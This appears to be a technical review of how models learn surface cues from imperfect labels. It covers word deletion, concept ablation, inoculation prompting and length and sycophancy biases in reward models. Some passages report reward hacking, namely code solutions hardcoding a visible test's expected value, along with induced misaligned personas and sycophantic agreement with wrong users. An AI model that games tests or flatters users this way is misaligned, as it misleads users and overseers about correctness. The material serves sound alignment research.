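A small p often leaves the seed word in place, while a p very close to 1 leaves nothing to learn from. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

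p = (n_s / (n_s + n_c))^(1/n_c)

Dong and colleagues set n_s to 1 and count every word as informative except punctuation and very common words such as "the". The median labeled AG News document then has 27 informative words, which gives a best p of about 0.88 and a chance of success of about 0.85. With 140 informative words, as in the broad version of 20 Newsgroups, the best p is about 0.97 and the chance of success is about 0.96.

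On average, this leaves the classifier only about three of the 27 informative words to train on, or five of the 140. Deleting roughly 90% of the words or more nevertheless gave the highest accuracy, as the formula predicts. The best share to delete was smaller for short documents.

Deleting words also makes overfitting harder, which could help whether or not it removes the cue. On the two versions of 20 Newsgroups, Dong and colleagues tested deleting words at random while always keeping the seed words. Accuracy was significantly lower than with ordinary random deletion, even though each document kept only one or two extra words. When they removed every seed word first and then deleted others at random, accuracy was only slightly higher than with ordinary random deletion. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing the seed words.

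Other ways of limiting overfitting did worse than random deletion, except for a form of dropout that blanks out whole words, which matched it but is nearly the same method. Early stopping worked less well alone than when combined with random deletion. Under the theory, early stopping should help when a student learns the concept before the cue, but BERT may have learned the seed words too quickly for that.

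### When deletion fails

Deleting the cue helps little when it is also the main evidence for the concept. In a post about hockey, the names of teams and players still indicate the topic after "hockey" is deleted. But in a short review, "superb" may be the only word that expresses an opinion, and deleting it leaves only the subject of the film. This may be why deletion did not help on Rotten Tomatoes, where the median labeled review has an estimated 13 informative words.

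That estimate counts words like "plot" and "actor" as informative, though they don't indicate sentiment. With 13 informative words, the best p is about 0.82 and the chance of success is 0.76. If only three of them express an opinion, the chance at the same p is 0.37. The dataset also had only 990 keyword labels, and selection kept half of them, so the small sample may be part of the problem.

On Rotten Tomatoes, replacing words worked better than deleting them at random. Dong and colleagues raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.4% by rewriting each document with a paraphrasing model, and to 76.7% by masking some of the words and filling them in with BERT. A substitute can preserve the opinion while removing the word that triggered the label. Dong and colleagues tuned these two methods but not random deletion, so the comparison favors replacement.

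A cue spread through the text is also hard to delete. With five cue words and 27 informative words, the best chance of success drops to 0.60. If there are equally many of each, it can't exceed 0.25, because r is then q(1 − q), where q is the probability that all the cue words are deleted. Even when the labeler used a single word, other words that often appear with it can reveal it. "Power" often comes before "windows" in posts about cars, so a student could learn to associate "power" with the computer label. If the supervisor judges by length, random deletion leaves the cue almost intact, since a long review with 90% of its words missing is still longer than a short one treated the same way.

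Random deletion works without a list of the seed words, but one must know that the cue consists of a few words. Dong and colleagues also tried it on labels from X-Class, a method that assigns topics by comparing a document's representation with those of the class names. It did not significantly improve results, which they think is because no particular word determines these labels. They consider finding a remedy for every kind of weak supervision an open problem.

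A stronger student could make deletion either more or less effective. It needs fewer of the remaining words to work out what a document is about, but it may also be better at guessing the deleted word. BERT was pretrained to fill in missing words, and it still benefited from deletion. It is harder to say whether a much larger model would. Models of up to 12 billion parameters learned Mallen and colleagues' list of 2,000 positive words, but none of those words were deleted, so that result doesn't test deletion.

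### Removing a concept from the activations

Two methods from 2025 aim to control what a language model learns without changing the labeled documents. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted concept from the model's internal activations. The developer looks for a direction in those activations that corresponds to the concept. During fine-tuning, the model then runs with that direction projected out. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the model uses

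h′ = h − (h · v)v

in place of h. Training then can't reduce the loss by making later layers rely on v, so it has to use other features. This can in principle handle cues that no single word carries, such as a writing style, but the developer still has to know which concept to look for and find its direction.

Like word deletion, this method has difficulty when the cue and the concept are hard to separate. If the sentiment direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v, removing v leaves 80% of the sentiment direction's length. At a similarity of 0.9, it leaves 44%. "Contains a favorable word" and "is favorable" may well have similar directions in a language model, in which case removing one would weaken the other.

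### Asking for the cue in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting works in the opposite way. The developer asks for the unwanted behavior in the training prompt, then leaves the request out when using the model. The AI company Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part in the work, explains that a model that already behaves this way when asked doesn't have to learn the behavior from the training data.

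Tan and colleagues illustrate this in one of two 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting*. They train a model on responses that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when that sentence is absent.

The restaurant-review experiment comes from the other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers and colleagues. Each prompt contained a review and a list of its topics, such as "food, service", which made the link between ambiance and high scores easier to learn. The researchers tried six inoculation prompts and trained at least ten models in each condition. Even the least effective prompt did substantially better than normal training with a warning added only at test time.

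Describing the link ("Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews") worked better than telling the model to give such reviews a higher score. Naming the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than naming ambiance. The method also worked in a version where food was the cue and the prompts did not list topics.

A developer can compare prompts before training. Wichers and colleagues measured how much each prompt made the untrained model rely on ambiance. They subtracted the model's accuracy on reviews where the link was reversed from its accuracy on reviews where the link held. The difference had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training, though they tested only six inoculation prompts and a few neutral or irrelevant ones. In three other settings, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

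A simple model accounts for this pattern. For reliance on a cue, it gives

final reliance = initial reliance + k (R_data − R_prompt)

Here R_data is the reliance that fits the training data best, and R_prompt is the reliance that the inoculation prompt produces before training. The initial and final values are for ordinary prompts, and k measures how well changes learned under the inoculation prompt carry over to ordinary prompts. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini and traits such as brevity and playfulness, k was usually close to 1.

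Suppose the initial reliance is 0.1, the data favor a reliance of 0.8, and k is 1. With an ordinary training prompt, R_prompt equals the initial reliance, and the model ends at 0.8. If the prompt already produces a reliance of 0.7, the model ends at 0.2, and if the prompt produces only 0.2, the model ends at 0.7.

The same equation applies to the behavior the developer wants, so a prompt that also brings out that behavior stops the model from learning it. In the GPT-4.1 mini test, the training responses were playful and brief, and asking for brevity let the model learn playfulness alone. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning either trait. The researchers attribute this to playful responses also tending to be empathetic.

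This could be a problem with a word-list supervisor. Suppose the training prompt tells the student to call a review positive whenever it contains a listed word. A student that follows the instruction already matches every label, so its loss is zero and training changes nothing. It keeps the ability to judge sentiment that it had from pretraining, which may be considerable. But if the task were unfamiliar, the student would learn nothing from the 80% of labels that are correct. The restaurant experiments do not test this, because their labels were true and the student could still learn from them once the prompt had accounted for ambiance.

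Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the exact value that one visible test expected. The visible test acts like a rule labeler that accepts anything with the right output. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. The researchers think that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without learning to cheat.

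The method can be fragile. In another test, a small model was trained on math conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right, so agreeing with the user was a reliable cue. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt far less effective. In preliminary experiments on the code task and one other, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training.

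Inoculation also depends on a prompt that can bring out the behavior. For some traits in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts had only a weak effect on the untrained model. The same might be true of an odd preference that a rater cannot put into words. An unnecessary inoculation prompt seems to do little harm, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used one on data without the unwanted behavior.

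The model may still have learned the cue. After inoculation, the restaurant model relied on ambiance more than before when a test prompt told it to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a more extreme case in models whose fine-tuning could lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, no model did so when tested without a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation). When the inoculation prompt was included at test time, the rate was 90%, and slight paraphrases of it also produced high rates.

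Checking for similar wording may miss some prompts that bring a suppressed behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produced in Qwen2.5 models just before the response. The closer this state was to the one during inoculated training, the more strongly the suppressed behavior returned. This closeness predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did, but the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviors.

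## Whether stronger pretrained models rely less on surface cues

Word deletion, concept ablation and inoculation prompts all require the developer to know something about the cue. These methods would matter less if stronger pretrained models favored the target concept on their own. Some experiments suggest that stronger models do, but nearly all of these experiments used correct labels.

### How much pretraining a preference takes

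A model may be able to detect a feature and still not use it to classify. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested separately how pretraining affects detection and use. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model similar to BERT. They pretrained 12 versions from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on 30 billion words.

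They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. In each task, a linguistic feature and a surface feature fitted the training labels equally well. For example, every sentence in the positive class might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also have "the" before "a", while the other sentences had neither. Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. The test sentences were built from different templates and were all conflict cases, in which the two features pointed to different classes, so the model's answers showed which feature it had used.

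Nearly all the models did well on control tasks with only one feature to learn, although models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words could not reliably learn two grammatical features. Most models could therefore detect the linguistic features, but they usually followed a surface feature instead when it also fitted the labels.

Warstadt and colleagues also tested how easily they could change this by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with disambiguating examples, whose labels fitted only the linguistic feature. With 10,000 training sentences, that means 10, 30 or 100 examples.

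| Pretraining text | Without disambiguating examples | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface feature | Models never fully switched, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface feature | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface feature | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface feature | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often the linguistic feature, but not always | About 0% |

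The result also depended on the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without disambiguating examples. They relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case, and somewhat less on word order and on whether it contained "the". Only the public model usually ignored "the" even when its presence matched every label.

The amount of pretraining text may not explain the whole difference. Only one model was pretrained on 30 billion words, and its text included sources that the others lacked, such as news. The models with less pretraining were also sometimes smaller.

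Lim and colleagues found a similar effect of pretraining in images of dogs and cats. A network trained from scratch relied on the shortcut, while the same kind of network pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. ImageNet contains many labeled dogs and cats, so this pretraining taught the network almost exactly the right concept, and a student rarely gets such direct preparation.

### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

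Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, studied word overlap, a cue that occurs naturally in datasets of sentence pairs. Sentences that share most of their words often mean much the same thing, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

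They fine-tuned models on ordinary datasets and tested them on pairs with many shared words. For natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), this overlap gave the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. The table shows accuracy on each half after one and six passes over the training data. Each figure is the median of six runs.

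| Model | Cue right, one pass | Cue wrong, one pass | Cue right, six passes | Cue wrong, six passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 97.3% | 3.6% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT, large | 91.1% | 27.6% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa, base | 99.4% | 9.7% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa, large | 99.8% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

After one pass through the training data, the larger RoBERTa did far better than the smaller one on examples where the cue was wrong, although their accuracy on the ordinary test set differed by only about two points. Longer training helped every model in the table on those examples.

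Bandel and colleagues measure how much a model relies on shared words as a cue that one sentence follows from another. They subtract its accuracy on pairs where the cue gives the wrong answer from its accuracy on pairs where the cue gives the right one. With longer training, this difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points for BERT base, but the model's average accuracy over the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%. It had mostly stopped using the cue without learning to tell the two kinds of pair apart. RoBERTa base's average accuracy rose from about 55% to 87%, so it did learn to distinguish them.

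Larger models had a less consistent advantage in paraphrase detection, where models judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The larger RoBERTa relied on the cue slightly more than the smaller one after six passes through the training data, and the larger ELECTRA (another model) did so after one pass. The best accuracy on question pairs where the cue was wrong was only 42%.

Fewer than 0.1% of the inference training examples contradict the cue. Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn better from such rare cases because of their pretraining. As indirect evidence, they compared how well base and large models predicted words in unseen text. The large models were 4–8% better on probable sentences and 15–33% better on improbable ones.

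### Cues in few-shot prompts

Flipping the labels on the examples in a prompt swayed larger models more than smaller ones, and planting cues in the examples can do the same. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a neutral word or sentence to all the prompt examples of one class, then to test texts from the other class. A model that had picked up the planted cue would misclassify those texts.

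One study tested GPT-2 and OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters and concluded that larger models use shortcuts more. On one set of film reviews, a planted word reduced the accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from 90% to 84%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter model from 96% to 75%.

The trend is less clear across all their results. In eight comparisons, covering four datasets and two kinds of cue, the largest OPT model lost more accuracy than the smallest in six. It had lower accuracy on the conflict cases in only five, because it often started from a higher level. The smallest GPT-2 model was right on only about half of the ordinary reviews, so it had little accuracy to lose.

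The trend also doesn't hold for OPT on a different kind of task, finding a film director's name or a departure date in a text. The largest OPT model lost less accuracy than the smallest in all four comparisons, but Tang and colleagues describe the trend as holding for both kinds of task.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also reports that larger models relied more on misleading surface patterns in natural language inference. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did better than smaller models on most of the test sets. Apparently the larger model could avoid the shortcuts but did not do so by default.

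The feature a model picks up from a prompt depends on the task as well as the model. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples in which two features fitted the labels equally well, then tested them on cases where the features predicted different labels. On reviews, both models strongly favored sentiment over length, punctuation and individual words such as "food". On toxic comments, neither had a clear preference.

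On pairs of texts, the base model tended to follow shallow cues such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions favored the intended task. That training may have included similar tasks. If so, it taught the model to prefer particular concepts rather than to resist shallow cues in general.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples contained a misleading pattern. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers. They suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

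One of their patterns shows why. In the affected examples of a question-answering task, the preferred response was always "no answer". When the share of these examples rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 44% to 12% | 27% to 27% |
| 8 billion | 48% to 13% | 31% to 25% |
| 70 billion | 47% to 7% | 35% to 33% |

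The largest model lost the most with ordinary fine-tuning, which is how most strong students are trained, but it lost little with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones.

Some of the other patterns are poor tests of whether a model relies on a cue. In one, correct math solutions always contained a certain common word. A model could learn to include that word every time and still get the right answer, so its accuracy would not reveal the shortcut.

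In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental cues in the data that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They could trace these cues in Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, because its developers published the training data. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

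The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 share the same fine-tuning data, which makes them useful for comparing sizes. Murray and colleagues measured three learned correlations, including one between questions in Malay or Indonesian and very short answers. The smallest model followed the correlations most consistently, but all three models had learned them to a significant degree, so a fiftyfold increase in size reduced this reliance somewhat at most.

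In another case, about 250 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training prompts asked about inventions credited to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers correctly rejected the premise. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models on different mixes of examples, adding questions with true premises or removing some of the false ones reduced the mistake, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false premises. The added questions worked as disambiguating examples because their answers matched the facts but not the cue.

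Murray and colleagues found similar failures in commercial models from late 2025. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The model gave the correct sum, but something about the question still triggered a rebuttal.

They also ran an automated search for prompts that made each model behave inappropriately, and judged the 75 strongest results for each behavior. For unwarranted contradictions, 52% of these results were clear failures for Haiku 4.5, 39% for the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and 9% for Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. For unnecessary code, the figures were 28%, 15% and 32%. These percentages measure how easily a search can find failures, not how often they occur in normal use. The training data for these models are not public, so the researchers could not trace the failures to particular cues.

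*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading visual patterns and found that even the best models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial counterexamples helped with patterns the models had not trained on but reduced their overall performance.

### When a stronger shortcut helps

All of these experiments treat the shortcut as an obstacle, but in one artificial setting, making the shortcut more reliable helped some models learn the true rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small Transformers from scratch on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The correct label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

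They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gave the correct label. The shares included 50%, at which the shortcut was useless, and 90%. They trained each model 30 times and counted a run as successful if the model got all 2,048 conflict cases right at any point. An attention head is the part of a Transformer that selects which items in the input to use.

| Model | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
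|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang propose that the two-layer models succeed in stages. The models quickly learn the shortcut, which makes their loss small on most examples, so those examples have little further effect on training. The loss stays large on the conflict cases, which then become the main influence on training. A two-layer model has room to learn the true rule alongside the shortcut, while a one-layer model has to use the same parameters for both. When the shortcut is right only half the time, the model never learns it, so this process does not start.

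The measurements partly fit this account. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, gradients in the two-layer, two-head model were about 17 times as large for conflict cases as for other examples, though this ratio varied a lot between runs. In successful runs, attention also moved away from the largest number.

But large gradients on conflict cases are not enough to explain success. A model that uses only the shortcut has the lowest loss when it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The pull of an example on the model's output is the gap between its predicted probability and the label. This is 0.1 for an example that fits the shortcut and 0.9 for a conflict case, a ratio of nine to one. Because there are nine times as many examples that fit the shortcut, the total pulls cancel:

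0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9

A model stuck on the shortcut should therefore show a ratio of about nine. The one-layer, one-head model, which never succeeded at 90%, had a ratio of 8.8. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational and that they have not tested the mechanism by intervening on the gradients.

The same results have another possible explanation. To tell whether a sum is odd or even, a model has to know whether each number is odd or even. Learning the shortcut may teach part of this skill, which the model can then extend to the other numbers. If so, the shortcut helps only because it is part of the true rule, and a shortcut based on a background or a writing style would not help.

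The effect of model size also varied. In a version of the task that used remainders after division by three, the simplest one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs at one setting, while no two-layer model exceeded 27%. Success didn't always last. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the two-layer, two-head model reached perfect accuracy at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later went back to nearly following the shortcut.

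### When the conflict cases favor the cue

In nearly all of these experiments, the training labels either fitted the cue and the concept equally well or favored the concept when the two conflicted. The rare exceptions that helped RoBERTa, and the 10% of examples that may have helped the two-layer Transformers, all had correct labels. A rule labeler gives every conflict case the cue's label, so learning from those cases would work against the concept.

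This effect could be strong in the review example. Suppose a pretrained student starts out following sentiment and gives its answer a probability of 0.95. The 800 reviews where sentiment matches the word list each have a pull of 0.05, which totals 40. The 200 conflict cases each have a pull of 0.95 toward the wrong label, which totals 190. Once the student has learned the word list, the labels don't push it back toward sentiment.

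Some advantages of stronger models could then become disadvantages. If larger models learn better from rare exceptions, they may also learn a labeler's mistakes from fewer examples. In Bandel and colleagues' inference task, fewer than one in 1,000 training examples contradicted the cue, whereas here one review in five has a label that contradicts its sentiment. Longer fine-tuning would also give the student more time to fit those mistakes. Similarly, Burns and colleagues' students often became less accurate late in training.

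A strong initial preference for the concept could still slow this down. In the closest test, Si and colleagues also tried to make the GPT-3 models follow the less natural feature, often a surface cue. One method was to include prompt examples whose labels fitted only that feature. The table shows how often the models followed that feature on conflict cases, averaged over all tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
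|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Examples that fit only the alternative feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |
| An instruction to use that feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |

The examples affected both models substantially, but the instruction-trained model still followed the alternative feature only about half the time. On reviews, it kept using sentiment even when some of the examples supported a cue such as punctuation. But these prompts held only a few examples, while fine-tuning can use thousands and changes the model's weights. After fine-tuning, models of up to 12 billion parameters learned Mallen and colleagues' positive-word rule.

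Warstadt and colleagues' sentences would allow a more direct test. Researchers could start with tasks on which a model already favors the linguistic feature, then add training examples in which the two features conflict and the label follows the surface feature, and count how many it takes to change the model's answers. If models with more pretraining needed more of these examples, that would be evidence that stronger students are less likely to copy the mistakes of a labeler that follows a surface rule, while needing fewer would be evidence that they are more likely to.

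## Human raters who judge by length, tone and agreement

A developer can look up the cue a keyword labeler uses, but nobody writes down the cues human raters use. When raters choose between two chatbot answers, researchers have to infer from those choices whether the raters favored the better answer or just the longer, more confident, better formatted or more agreeable one.

Developers usually train an assistant on such choices in two steps. They first train a reward model, a language model that gives each answer a score, to predict which answers raters choose. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters' choices depend on a cue such as length, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers with that cue, and the assistant can then learn to produce more of it.

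### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose raters who see two equally good answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which reproduces the 60% rate exactly.

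But anyone who uses these scores to pick the better answer will get the longer one every time, while a majority vote among three of the raters would pick it only 65% of the time. A reward model can therefore look much more biased than its raters when it has only copied them, which makes it harder to show that reward models exaggerate a cue.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the role of length through the whole procedure on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, human raters chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the preferred one was the answer written from the prompt that asked for better output.

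The researchers trained a reward model on each set, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how strongly each reward model's scores correlated with length among eight answers to the same question. They also discarded pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then retrained on the balanced data.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
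|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Always choosing the longer answer would match only 55.7% of the human choices in WebGPT, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. The model had learned little besides length, and when trained on length-balanced data it did barely better than guessing, although balancing also left it with fewer examples. The Stack results are more encouraging, since the balanced model still predicted many preferences and its scores had almost no correlation with length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation.

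Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference for each training pair to see why a weak cue mattered so much. The difference stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the model usually favored the longer answer, even in pairs where the shorter one was labeled as better. A small set of easy examples may therefore have had disproportionate influence. This fits the earlier findings on availability, because length is much easier to extract than quality.

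### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, the habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted

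P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 otherwise. Each α measures how much raters favor that feature when the others are equal. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted raters' choices, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers in three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

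Sharma and colleagues created conflict cases by collecting 266 misconceptions and writing prompts in which a user states one of them. They tested the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no explanation, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of detail. When the correction explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

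Crowdworkers who compared the same answers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They could not look anything up, and the researchers had used another reward model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates. The answers were also addressed to someone else, so a good argument for a falsehood may have convinced the crowdworkers who chose the agreeing one, which is a different weakness from liking to hear their own opinion repeated.

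Written principles do not necessarily remove the preference for sycophantic answers. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the Gemma language model judged answers in place of human raters, using principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy positive weight.

### What choices alone cannot settle

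A longer answer may actually be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, but level off beyond about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). It concludes that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real informativeness. Most open-ended questions have no answer key that could be used to check how much of it does.

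Suppose one rater picks the longer answer without reading either, while another reads both and picks the more informative one, which is usually longer. The two may make nearly the same choices, and a reward model trained on either set could learn to rely on length. With the first rater, the model would be learning the heuristic that produced the labels. With the second, whose labels are correct, it would be learning a shortcut the rater didn't use, like a network that classifies birds by their backgrounds. Better raters would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

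A regression like that of Sharma and colleagues can separate these cases only if it includes the right features and measures them well. They used GPT-4 to measure the features, and it may share some of the raters' biases. The features also tend to occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that sycophantic answers tend to differ in length from others. In one experiment, training an assistant to exploit either the length bias or the sycophancy bias in a reward model also increased the other.

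### Edits that change only the cue

Editing an answer to change one feature avoids much of this difficulty. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to increase one feature, for instance by padding it with redundant phrases. Because rewriting can change other things too, the model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions.

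They made 100 such pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They also scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data. On average, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Always counting the higher-scored response as a reward model's choice can exaggerate a preference but can't reverse it. The difference in sign is therefore better evidence than a high win rate that the reward models had learned something these raters did not want.

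The average hides large differences between features:

- **Lists:** The reward models and the raters favored lists about equally often, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Here the reward models seem to have copied a human preference.
- **Agreement:** The reward models chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than the raters, who chose it about half the time.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** The reward models favored both far more than the raters did, and disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs.

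The disagreement rate alone is a poor measure of how much a judge relies on a cue. The reward models disagreed with the raters on 40.6% of the agreement pairs, but two judges who each chose the agreeable answer half the time for unrelated reasons would disagree on 50%. General-purpose language models used as judges, such as GPT-4o, were more clearly biased toward agreement, choosing the agreeable answer 75–85% of the time.

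Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, so a slight advantage in the labels had become a strong preference in the reward models. The researchers suggest that people noticed jargon more when it was the only difference between two answers. Jargon may also accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, so the reward models could have learned a shortcut from reasonable labels.

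The edits also have limits. Padding makes an answer longer without adding the information that longer answers usually contain, so raters who dislike padding may still have good reasons to choose longer answers. Making an answer vague removes specific content, which changes its quality as well as its style. The people who judged the edited pairs did not label the training data, so their tastes may differ from the labelers'.

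The same kind of edit can supply disambiguating examples for training. Bharadwaj and colleagues added one of the features to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep scoring the original winners higher. Average disagreement with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, for which disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. It rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and agreement, because the reward models had not favored those features too much before and now favored them too little.

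### Newer and larger reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected for it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the state of the art, on school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, which a language model then expanded to about 477. A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct solution equally often whether it is short or expanded.

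The oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, did much better when the correct solution was long. Several of the newer models did worse in that case, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. Yet one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to score longer answers higher on a general benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A reward model can penalize padding even when its scores rise with length overall, so someone who looked only at the correlation would have inferred the wrong bias.

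All five reward models also penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both versions of an answer were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model favored responses that agreed with it.

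| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |

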